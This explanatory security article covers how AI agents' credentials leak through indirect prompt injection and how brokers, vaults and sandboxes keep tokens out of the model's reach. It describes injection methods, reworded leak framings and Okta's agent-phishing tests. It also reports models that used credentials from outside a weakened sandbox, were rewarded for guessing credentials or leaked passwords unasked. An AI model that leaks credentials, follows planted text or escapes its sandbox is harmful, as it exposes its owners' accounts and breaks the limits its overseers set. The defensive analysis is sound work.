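# Keeping an AI agent's credentials out of its model's context and away from untrusted content

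## How an agent uses a credential, and how untrusted text reaches it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that the text it produces leads to actions. It might edit a program, send an email or change a record in a database. Most of the services it acts on require a credential, such as a password, key or token, to prove that the sender of a request has permission. Agents also read a lot of text that other people wrote, including web pages, documents and bug reports, and some of those people may be hostile. An agent that reads a stranger's text while it holds its owner's credentials may use those credentials for the stranger or hand them over.

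Suppose a software company keeps some of its code in a public repository (a shared store of source code and its history) and the rest in private ones. Anyone with an account can file an issue, meaning a bug report or a request, against the public repository. The company's agent reads each new issue, labels it, looks for the likely cause and posts a public comment in reply. Because the cause is often in unpublished code, the agent can also read the private repositories. There is a decent reason for each of these permissions, and a single token grants them all.

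### One tool call, there and back

A language model on its own only produces text. The rest of the work falls to the harness, an ordinary program that calls the model, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow much the same pattern. Suppose a stranger reports that the company's software crashes when it exports large files. The issue-sorting agent might then go through these steps:

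1. The harness assembles a prompt from the company's standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the text of the issue.
2. The model produces a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool (here, code search) and its arguments (a repository and a search phrase).
3. The harness passes the call to an executor, the component that carries it out by running code or by calling another service's API, the set of requests that the service accepts from programs.
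4. The executor sends a web request to the service that hosts the code, with the company's token in one of the request's headers.
5. The service checks that the token permits reading that repository and sends back the matching lines.
6. The harness adds those lines to the prompt and calls the model again.

The loop repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. Posting the public comment takes one more round.

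Whatever comes back in step 6 stays in the model context, which is all the text the model reads when it produces its next output. Bolin explains that each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, including tool results. This continues until the conversation grows too long and the harness replaces it with a shorter version. A line from a stranger's issue can therefore still be in the context many steps later, when the agent is working on something else.

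The token, by contrast, was used only in step 4. The model didn't need to see it to ask for a search. Codex already handles one credential this way. The harness puts the key for the model service in a header of its web request, while the server builds the prompt from the request's body.

The executor is often several programs with different protections. Codex, for example, runs shell commands in a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and network addresses they can reach. Tools provided through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources, are outside that sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

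### Where credentials lie

Credentials are often kept close to the model, even if it never needs to see them. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes the dominant arrangement as exposing secrets directly to the agent's process through environment variables, local files or forwarding sockets (local connections that let a program use a key held elsewhere). The common places to keep credentials differ in who can read them.

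| Where the credential lies | Does it enter the model context unasked? | Can code that the agent runs read it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt or tool definition | Yes, on every call | Only if a copy sits on the same machine |
| Environment variable | No | Yes, if the code inherits that environment |
| Configuration file | No, but a file-reading tool can bring it in | Yes, unless the sandbox hides the file |
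| Cloud metadata service | No | Yes, unless something blocks the local address |
| Secret store that the agent may query | No, but the answer to a query does | Yes |

The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions, and a tool definition describes a tool's purpose and arguments. Both are text in the model's context, so a developer who pastes a key into either one exposes it to the model even without an attack.

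An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a program at startup, and the program's subprocesses usually inherit it. A developer who launches an agent from a terminal often passes it every token in the session's environment variables. According to *Secure agent setup*, documentation from the open-source project Apache Magpie, the agent never reads these variables directly, but a shell command that it starts does. If the command prints one of them, the harness returns the output to the model as a tool result.

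Configuration files are the most scattered of these places. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for users of the company's Claude models, lists the usual ones: `.env` files with API keys and database passwords, Git's plaintext password store, login files for the three large cloud providers, Docker and Kubernetes settings, package-registry tokens and private keys. The guide adds that even read-only access to a code directory can expose credentials. Read-only access stops an agent from changing files, but the agent can still copy the secrets in them.

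A program on a rented cloud machine often has to call the provider's other services, and it needs a credential to do so. Amazon Web Services (AWS) supplies one through its metadata service, a web address that works only from inside the machine. Software there sends a local request and receives temporary, frequently changed credentials for whatever role the owner has assigned to the machine. According to AWS's security blog, this spared customers from writing long-lived keys into their programs. But AWS's *Use instance metadata to manage your EC2 instance* cautions that potentially any software running on the machine can view the metadata. That is tolerable when the owner chose all the software, but much less so when a model has just written some of it after reading a stranger's bug report.

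Even a proper secret store does not prevent a credential from reaching the model's context if the agent may query the store. According to AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents*, an agent with shell or API access can retrieve a secret as plain text into its context, and the secret can then leak into the conversation history, logs or later tool calls.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes an early design of the company's hosted agent service that ran the code Claude generated in the same container as the credentials. To steal the credentials, an attacker only had to get Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then have used them to start new, unrestricted sessions and give those sessions work.

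### Tokens that work for whoever holds them

Most of these credentials are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard that defines their use, specifies that anyone who has such a token can use it to access the associated resources without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. In practice, a program adds one line to its web request, containing the word "Bearer" and then the token. The service that hosts the company's code cannot distinguish the issue-sorting agent from a stranger who has copied the token.

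The standard therefore calls for protecting bearer tokens from disclosure in storage and in transport. An agent can also expose a token while using it. Jin and colleagues observe that an agent with direct access to a credential can both use and reveal it, and that it can reveal the credential without printing it. A model can transform a token, summarise it or pass it along in the arguments of a later tool call. A filter that looks for the exact string will miss some of these disclosures.

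A thief can use the token only within its scope, which is the set of resources and actions it permits, and only while it remains valid. In the example, the scope covers all of the company's private repositories.

### Why a bug report can steer the agent

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Security researchers call the injection indirect when the text arrives in retrieved content, meaning anything the agent fetches during its task. The attacker never interacts with the system directly and only has to write something it will later read. The company's agent is meant to read issues from strangers, so an attacker can reach it by filing one issue.

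Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form reaches a database and runs as a command. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the text can't run as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection has no equivalent fix and may never be fully preventable, because a language model doesn't distinguish between data and instructions. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no separate channel for instructions.

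Harnesses label the text they give the model. In Codex, every item in the initial prompt has a role, and the roles are ranked by priority, from the system's instructions down to the assistant's own messages. But the labels are part of the text the model reads. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, describe the problem as architectural, since instructions and outside data have different levels of trust but enter the model as a single sequence and pass through the same layers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

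In an experiment in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the role a model internally assigned to text depended on the text's style and hardly at all on its role label. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to read the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. Text in the style of one role registered as that role with 85% probability when the labels were correct, 83% when they were removed, and 85% when they were all wrong.

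That case study used one open model, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. They also found that attacks succeeded more often when the classifiers scored the planted text as closer to a trusted role. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% for the text least like a trusted role to 70% for the text most like one.

Models don't always fall for planted text. In the same paper, ordinary injected commands succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one. But an attacker can choose the wording, and can try to find phrasing that gets past a defence that depends on how text sounds. Even a model that notices the attack may not respond safely. Gupta and Tembey cite earlier work by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which examined 634 turns where a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of them, the model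 explicitly recognised the risk and took a non-defensive action anyway. A larger model may well do better.

An attacker who gets the company's agent to follow an instruction can extract the token, if the agent can read it, and use it from elsewhere. The attacker can also leave the token where it is and have the agent read a private repository and put what it finds in a public comment. The second attack leaks no credential, and the company has allowed every request the agent makes. Researchers have disclosed very similar attacks against real products.

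### From a pasted key to lasting damage

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide credential exposure and misuse into five stages. The first is introduction, in which someone puts a reusable secret into a message, a prompt template, a source file, a tool definition or an MCP server's configuration. The second is propagation, in which the secret is copied into the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. The third is the trigger, which prompts disclosure or misuse and may be an injection, a malicious tool response or a model error. The fourth is execution, in which a token with broad permissions authorises harmful reads, writes, deletions or publishing. The last is persistence, in which a long-lived bearer token keeps working outside the original agent and session, beyond the company's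 control.

If the company's developer had written the token into the system prompt, the first two stages would have been complete before any stranger filed an issue. Kenney and colleagues regard these two stages as "eliminable by construction". When no reusable credential enters the model context, or any part of the running system that the agent can see, most of the places that would have kept a copy never receive one. They hold that custody alone does not address execution or persistence, because an agent that holds no secret can still carry out an operation that is both authorised and destructive.

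That argument is stronger for execution than for persistence, because an attacker who cannot get the token out of the agent has nothing to replay later. The paper's ratings, which multiply likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25, reflect this. Moving credentials into a vault lowers the rating for replay of long-lived tokens from 20 to 8. The remaining risk presumably comes from tokens that leak by some other route and still work months later. The rating for connections with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15. These ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, and they come from employees of Corvic AI, whose vault the paper also tests, so their order deserves more weight than the exact numbers.

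### Least privilege and the confused deputy

A vault does not prevent every harm, and Kenney and colleagues trace the harm that remains to two ideas from the era of shared mainframes. One is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

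Applying least privilege means asking whether the company's issue-sorting agent needs every private repository or just the two that hold the export code, and whether it could do without private code if an engineer handled diagnosis. But the privileges an agent needs depend on its job. If the company wants an agent that consults private code and then answers in public, even the smallest sufficient set includes the dangerous combination of reading private code and posting publicly.

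The other idea comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators gave the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record statistics on its own use. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

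The user never had permission to touch that file. Hardy blames the compiler's two sources of authority, one from the user who ran it and one from its licence, which it could not keep apart. The code that wrote the output had been correct until somebody granted the licence. Tymshare's first repair let the compiler specify which authority it was using for each request, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, single objects that identify a resource and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler could write there without using its own licence.

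A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. The issue-sorting agent's case is much the same, with the agent in place of the compiler, the stranger in place of the user and the private repositories in place of the billing file. Hiding the licence from the compiler would not have protected the billing file.

The agent's case is worse than the compiler's, because the compiler's programmers could in principle mark which master each request served. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because they cannot reliably separate their operator's words from a stranger's, and so cannot reliably determine on whose behalf they are acting. On this view, it is sensible to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack rather than try to rule it out entirely.

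### Four views of the remedy

Anthropic similarly describes the risk of deploying its own agents in terms of how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The potential damage is called the blast radius, which covers everything an attacker could read, change or spend after one successful attack. Current deployments use four approaches to reducing these risks, and many combine them.

The first is to rely on the model, training and instructing it to recognise planted commands and to refuse to reveal or misuse a secret.

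Another approach is to keep credentials where the agent cannot read them. A credential broker, which is a trusted component outside the agent, holds the credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf.

A third camp would give each credential as little power as possible, by narrowing its scope and making it expire soon, so that an attacker gains little by stealing or misusing it.

The last would authorise actions outside the model, with fixed rules in ordinary code, or a person, allowing or blocking each one regardless of the model's reasoning.

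## The case for relying on the model to guard secrets

A company whose agent can read a password is relying on the model not to reveal or misuse it, whether or not anyone chose this. For example, if the issue-sorting agent's token is in an environment variable, a short command can print it, and the only protection is that the model may decline to write that command.

Developers try to strengthen that protection with training, confidentiality rules in the system prompt, and classifiers, which are separate models that check what the agent reads or is about to do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes all of these as shaping what an agent tends to do, not what it can do.

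People who defend leaving some secrets within the agent's reach argue that the model is now good enough to make the risk acceptable. Few people claim that the model is sufficient protection by itself. Anthropic publishes some of the best figures of any developer for resisting prompt injection, and still writes that protection in the model "can't stand alone". According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

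### What the model can do that a vault cannot

The simplest argument for relying on the model is that the protection comes with it, so a developer who gives an agent a terminal on a laptop doesn't have to build or run anything else. The protection also improves whenever the developer switches to a better model. A coding agent needs its user's files, shell and network to be of much use, so isolating it takes work, and Anthropic accepts that the model has to compensate where no outside barrier is available.

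A better argument is that the model can prevent harms that don't depend on where a credential is kept. A vault would not stop the issue-sorting agent from copying private code into a public comment. The model, unlike a vault, might detect that a request for the billing system's source code is out of place in a crash report.

The model's own behaviour matters too, because an agent can misuse a credential with no attacker involved. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could complete only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%. This large improvement benefits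 every operator who has left a credential exposed. However, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Training can also teach a model to guess credentials. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model, sold with stricter and looser safeguards) reports that some of its computer-use training exercises inadvertently rewarded this behavior. The behavior spread to other computer-use exercises, and Anthropic removed the exercises that had rewarded it from later training runs.

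### How often attacks get through

Models have also become better at resisting planted text. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as calling Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet" and saying that this excited him more than any of its other test scores. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the figures behind the remark, which appear below alongside Anthropic's earlier and later figures.

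| Model | Published | Benchmark | Success on one attempt | Success over repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | Indirect Prompt Injection, enlarged | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 |
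| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Indirect Prompt Injection, enlarged | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 |

The AI security company Gray Swan produced both benchmarks. They contain different attacks, so the first row does not show that Opus 4.7 was more robust than Opus 4.8.

The Opus 4.7 figures show how a small risk grows when an attacker can keep trying. If 100 attempts were independent and each had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

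1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%.

The measured figure is 5 to 6%. Rounding could explain the whole difference, since a rate of 0.055% also rounds to 0.1% and would give 5.4%. But attempts against the same target are not really independent. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time in a tenth of scenarios and never works in the rest. The average is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker should have succeeded in about 63% of the vulnerable scenarios, or 6.3% of all of them. Learning from failures would raise the attacker's success rate, because later attempts would be better than the first. So the success rate for a persistent attacker has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from the single-attempt rate.

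Some attackers don't need to keep trying the same agent. In an example from Anthropic, someone sends one malicious email to a thousand inboxes, where a thousand agents may read and summarise it. If each agent had a 0.1% chance of obeying, the attack would succeed once on average, and the attacker might not care whose inbox it was.

Fable 5.1 did best on the enlarged benchmark, which has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected because they worked across many models. Most of its few failures came when it operated a computer through the screen. When it called tools, as the issue-sorting agent does, no attack succeeded within 15 attempts. Attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and the rate for most other models was between 24% and 53%. The protection an operator gets from relying on the model therefore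 depends heavily on which model they use.

The two rows for Opus 5 are a reason for caution, because a model's measured resistance depends partly on the attacks used in the test. Its 15-attempt rate more than doubled between July and September, although the model was the same. Over that period, the published results gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Gray Swan began testing with classifiers that pass some requests to an older model.

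Anthropic likewise warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security. It also reports tests against Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to improve its attacks. The newest version of Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and at least once in 38 of the scenarios. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and at least once in every scenario.

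Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on, so these figures are not estimates of what happens in ordinary use. A real attacker seldom knows the target so well and risks detection with each new attempt. In the Fable 5.1 test, a cybersecurity classifier passed about 64% of requests to the older Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came through those requests, and none through the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The newer model may be far more robust than you would conclude from the headline figure, although the requests that the classifier left alone may have been easier to resist. Customers get the fallback along with the model, so 56.87% is the relevant result for them.

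### The same leak in different words

A model can refuse an attack in one wording and obey it in another, which is one reason resistance is hard to measure. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) measured how much the wording matters. They gave an agent a fake session token, a rule against sending it anywhere except one trusted address, and a web page to summarise. The attacker controlled only the page. Each trial paired a clean page with a poisoned one, and an attack counted as a success only if the agent leaked the token with the poisoned page but not with the clean one. The agent took a single step, and its tools recorded what it tried to send without sending it.

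The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and four small open models. All were well behind the frontier by August 2026, when the paper appeared, so the leak rates are weak evidence about current models. The effect of the attacks' wording is more interesting. GPT-4o resisted ten openly worded kinds of attack in all 200 trials. When Rahman and Kim presented the same leak as a routine technical step in the task, GPT-4o leaked the token in 40% of trials. Two of the eight versions they tried worked every time. Five of the six models leaked far more often under the reworded attacks than under the open ones. The exception, a Mistral model, had already leaked in about a quarter of trials under the open attacks.

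The researchers next wrote five paraphrases of one successful version and ran each ten times against GPT-4o. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100% and averaged 52%. An attacker who tried two of the five, picked at random, would succeed 82% of the time, and one who tried three would succeed 96% of the time. Because success varied so much between paraphrases, an attacker whose wording fails gains far more by changing it than by repeating it.

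That 96% applies to an attacker who already has a working template. When Rahman and Kim wrote 13 framings from scratch, none worked in 130 trials. A working template seems hard to invent but easy to reuse, so one that became public would help many attackers.

The confidentiality rule had little effect. Removing it raised the success rate of the reworded attacks only from 31.9% to 38.1%, well within the variation between identical runs. The model had apparently treated the planted step as part of its task and never connected it with the rule. A longer rule, which listed particular ways of disclosing the token and forbade disclosure "in any form", brought the rate down to zero in 120 trials. When the researchers kept the list but removed "in any form", the rate went back up to 48.8%.

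Fine-tuning a model to ignore injected commands had a similar weakness. SecAlign, a published defence that does this, stopped a standard injection in all 20 trials, while the same model without SecAlign followed the injection every time. Against the reworded attacks, the SecAlign model still leaked in 32.5% of trials.

One result in the paper also favours relying on a vendor's protections. The deployed ChatGPT product resisted all 48 valid attempts with wordings of this kind, although some of those wordings had worked every time against GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. Rahman and Kim could not tell whether the product used a different model, a filter or a stricter prompt. With only 48 trials, the true success rate of such attempts could be as high as 7.4%.

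### Checking the text and checking the action

An operator need not ask the same model to do the work and spot the attack. Rahman and Kim used GPT-4o mini as a separate detector whose only task was to decide whether a page contained an instruction to disclose, encode or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 reworded pages and none of the clean ones. As an agent, GPT-4o mini had leaked the token in 62.5% of trials with the same family of attacks, evidently not because it was unable to recognise them.

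However, the detector's prompt described the behaviour to look for, so the researchers treat its perfect score as an upper bound. An attacker who knows about a detector can also write text to get past it. Anthropic's detectors, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, cut the stronger Shade attacker's success against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the detectors.

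Claude Code's auto mode combines the detectors with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so a planted instruction has to get past both. It also spares users many approval requests, and by September 2026 it was the default. In a test of 110 scenarios in which Fable 5.1 used a web browser, 2.64% of attacks succeeded without these safeguards and none succeeded with auto mode on. However, Anthropic had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, not against auto mode.

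Auto mode does less well at stopping "overeager" behaviours, in which an agent does more than its user wanted. In May, Anthropic reported that auto mode caught roughly 83% of these before they took effect, which leaves about one in six. An agent that can read a stray token might be overeager in this sense by using it to get past an obstacle. The 83% figure does not measure how often auto mode stops planted instructions.

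### When the attacker speaks as the user

Detectors of this kind look for a mismatch between the user's request and instructions to the agent in other text. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher ran an internal exercise with no such mismatch, because the harmful instructions were in the user's own prompt. The researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, as a colleague might when asking for help. It read like ordinary setup instructions, but one step had the agent send the employee's AWS credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs.

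Anthropic explains that its model-level defences rely on the user's intent. The employee had typed the instruction, so it came with the user's authority, and a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. The company adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. A filter could block anything resembling a key from going to an unknown address, whoever asks, but it would be a fixed limit on what the agent may do, not a judgement of intent. Anthropic recommends such limits here, in the form of controls on outgoing traffic and file boundaries that keep the credentials out of the agent's reach.

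After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on the company's internal Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack, which made the prompt a possible indirect injection. The team added a marker string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Okta, a company that sells identity management, found other ways in which a user's authority can mislead an agent. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people often run on their own computers and control through a messaging app. In one test, they assumed that an attacker had taken over the user's Telegram account and could use it to control the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had full access to the computer. As the attacker, they asked the agent to fetch a login token but not to show it in the chat, because that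 would be a security risk. The agent praised their caution and displayed the token on the computer's own screen instead. After a reset erased its memory of doing so, it sent the attacker a picture of that screen. Each request looked fairly harmless on its own, and the agent no longer had the context that connected them.

Some agents leaked secrets without being pressured. An agent running on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model built without the usual safeguards, was supposed to fill in an enquiry form on a mock pie shop's website. It put its whole store of passwords and keys into the email field, although nobody had asked for them. In another test, an agent handed over a token for a Gmail account, then immediately warned that the token was exposed and that the user should revoke it.

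Kirk and Daly also saw safeguards work. Agents running on Claude often recognised a malicious request, especially after repeated attempts, and stayed wary for the rest of the conversation. One acknowledged that it had live credentials in its context and refused to write code that would expose them. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, Kirk says that tricking an agent means working "long and slow". But one agent became so suspicious that it refused to explain how it stored a session token, even though that information was public.

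Okta's account describes individual episodes and gives no success rates, so it can't show how common such failures are. In several of the tests, the attacker already controlled the user's account at the start. Okta also sells products that restrict what agents can access. But Kirk and Daly's main recommendation, to limit what an agent can reach, doesn't depend on the rates, because an agent can't expose a secret it was never given.

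## The case for keeping credentials where the agent cannot read them

An agent can't reveal a credential it can't read. Anthropic writes that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that finds a "creative" path. The harmful prompt in the company's internal exercise would not have exposed any AWS keys if the agent had been unable to reach them.

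Supporters of keeping credentials out of the agent's reach want to avoid depending on the model's judgement. Kenney and colleagues hold that nobody should rely on a language model to enforce secrecy, whatever its instructions. A credential the agent cannot read is equally safe whether the model resists every attack or obeys them all. Anthropic adds that an operator who has isolated the agent's environment can let it run without approving each action.

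Keeping credentials where the agent cannot read them is meant to prevent theft, not misuse. An attacker who controls the agent can still have it make requests that the broker will authenticate. But unlike someone with a stolen token, that attacker can act only while the agent is running, and every request passes through the broker, which the owner controls and can use to log it.

### One request through a broker

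Since the agent still needs to use the credential, some other program has to add it to the request. With a broker in place, the issue-sorting agent's search of the company's private code might go like this:

1. Before the session starts, the company gives the real token to the broker and lists the addresses that may receive it. The sandbox gets a placeholder in the environment variable that would have held the token.
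2. The agent runs a code search. The search tool reads the placeholder and puts it in the request's authorization header, just as it would a real token.
3. The request goes to the broker, because the sandbox has no other route to the internet.
4. The broker compares the destination with the company's list. If the address isn't there, the broker either blocks the request or forwards it with the placeholder unchanged.
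5. If the address is on the list, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
6. The code host checks the token and returns the matching lines. Some brokers remove any credentials they find in the response before passing it to the sandbox.

The request changes in only one place:

| Part of the request | As it leaves the sandbox | As it reaches the code host |
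|---|---|---|
| Action | `GET /search/code?q=export` | `GET /search/code?q=export` |
| Host | `api.codehost.example` | `api.codehost.example` |
| Authorization | `Bearer placeholder-4821` | `Bearer`, then the company's real token |

If an attacker posts an issue that tricks the agent into printing its environment variables, the attacker learns `placeholder-4821`, which no service accepts. If the agent sends a request to the attacker's server, the broker doesn't replace the placeholder with the real credential, because the server's address isn't on the approved list.

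The placeholder is needed because many programs check for a credential before they do anything. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes this arrangement for agents that Google hosts. GitHub's command-line tool checks for a token on the local machine, so the agent gives it the word "dummy", which Google's proxy then replaces in requests to GitHub.

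The broker also has to decrypt a web request before it can change the headers, because requests normally stay encrypted between the sender and the service. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents*, an April 2026 investigation conducted from within Anthropic's hosted sandboxes, found that Anthropic's proxy decrypts each connection and re-encrypts it with its own certificate. The proxy's operator can therefore read everything the agent sends, including any token a developer has left in a header.

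### Where a swap is unsafe or impossible

The company's agent posts public comments through the code host. If the broker replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request to that host, a stranger could ask the agent to quote the placeholder in a reply. The broker would then put the real token in the comment, where anyone could read it, even though the agent had never seen the token.

Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the current documentation for its hosted agents, describes a setting that prevents this by limiting the swap to request headers, where most services expect a key. Anthropic warns that the request body is more exposed because it often contains material the agent is working with. If a customer leaves the setting out, the swap happens in both the headers and the body. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, offers an experimental kind of secret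 that works anywhere in the request.

Responses can also contain credentials, because some services accept a long-lived secret and return a short-lived token for the program to use. Anthropic's broker makes substitutions only in outgoing traffic, so the sandbox receives the new token in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to make such exchanges themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

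Swapping a placeholder for the real secret doesn't work if the program has to calculate something from the secret. Requests to AWS carry a signature that the sender computes from its key. A program in the sandbox would compute the signature from the placeholder, and AWS would reject the request. The keys in Anthropic's internal exercise were AWS credentials, so a simple placeholder could not have replaced them. A broker for AWS would have to sign the requests itself. Programs that check a key's format may also fail to start if they are given a placeholder.

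### How Anthropic, GitHub and Docker keep secrets out

Anthropic's early design for hosted agents put the credentials in the same container as the code that Claude generated. The replacement, which Anthropic described in April 2026, moved the harness out of the container and left only the sandbox there. Anthropic also considered limiting what the tokens could do instead, but objected that this is safe only if one assumes Claude can't do certain things with a limited token, and that such assumptions fail as models improve.

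Credentials for MCP tools are now stored in a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude calls one of these tools, the call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and uses it to contact the outside service, so neither the harness nor the sandbox receives the credential. The vault ties each credential to one server address, and nobody can change that address afterwards. Anthropic's API never returns a stored secret.

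In April, the vault held credentials only for MCP servers, according to the blogger hi120ki's *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*. Anthropic has since extended it to environment variables, using placeholders and lists of permitted addresses. Customers who host the sandbox themselves can get the same effect by running their own proxy. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) also mentions sandboxes from the hosting company Vercel, whose firewall adds credentials to outgoing requests.

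Pluto Security reports that vault secrets never entered the sandbox. The cloud metadata service, which is often another way to get credentials, was also unreachable. But the agent could read environment variables, mounted files and the system prompt, so the vault does not protect a key that a developer pastes into any of these. The sandbox also contained one working credential, a token for the outgoing proxy itself. Any process could read it, but the proxy rejected it when Pluto Security tried it from another container. The token listed every address the agent was allowed to contact, which would help an attacker decide where to send data.

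The vault is less effective at keeping users within the same company apart. Anyone with an API key for a workspace (an organisation's shared account area) can start a session with any vault in it. In hi120ki's example, Bob starts a session with Alice's vault, and his agent can then read and change her Notion pages, even though Bob never learns her token. hi120ki recommends letting only administrators manage the vaults directly, and has published an interface through which other users can register and use only their own credentials.

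GitHub faced a similar problem with Agentic Workflows, which run agents on its automation service, GitHub Actions. By default, everything in an Actions job shares one environment, so an agent could find tokens in environment variables, configuration files or logs. GitHub's *Under the hood* (March 2026) explains that the agent now runs in a container with no secrets. A firewall in a second container handles its internet traffic. A third container runs the MCP gateway, which starts the MCP servers and holds their credentials, and a fourth holds the key for the language model.

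This design is difficult for coding agents, which need compilers, scripts and other software from the host machine. Reinstalling it all inside the container would duplicate work and require more openings in the firewall. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to the host's files and covers selected paths with empty folders. The agent could still read a secret in a folder that nobody thought to cover. GitHub also assumes that an agent without secrets can do harm, so it checks the agent's changes before they take effect.

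Docker's sandboxes run on the user's computer, so the broker does too. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, a proxy on the host recognises requests to a known service and overwrites their authorization header. The sandbox holds only the placeholder `proxy-managed` instead of the real credential, which is usually kept in the operating system's password store. On a Linux server without such a store, the credential is kept in an ordinary file protected by file permissions. The proxy can also fetch credentials from a password manager when needed. For MCP tools, Docker, much like GitHub, uses a gateway that authenticates on the agent's behalf.

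People can package and share configurations for Docker's sandboxes, and each package can specify which addresses should receive a credential. A malicious package could specify an attacker's server, so Docker asks the user to approve each credential and its destinations when a third-party package in the newer format first runs. Packages in the older format skip this step.

Docker documents other exceptions. A package can turn off masking for OAuth, the standard by which a user grants a program access to an account, and the real token then enters the sandbox. The real token also enters if a user signs in through OAuth inside a sandbox that runs a third-party agent.

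| Design | What the agent holds | What adds the credential | A notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hosted agents | Nothing for MCP tools; a placeholder for environment variables | Proxies outside the sandbox | Tokens in responses arrive in readable form |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | No secrets | A tool gateway and a model proxy in separate containers | Host files are readable unless GitHub covers them |
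| Docker's sandboxes | A placeholder | A proxy on the user's computer | Some OAuth logins leave a real token inside |

A placeholder proxy gives an attacker more freedom than a tool gateway does. The proxy will authenticate any request the agent sends to a permitted address, whereas a gateway limits the agent to the calls that its tools offer.

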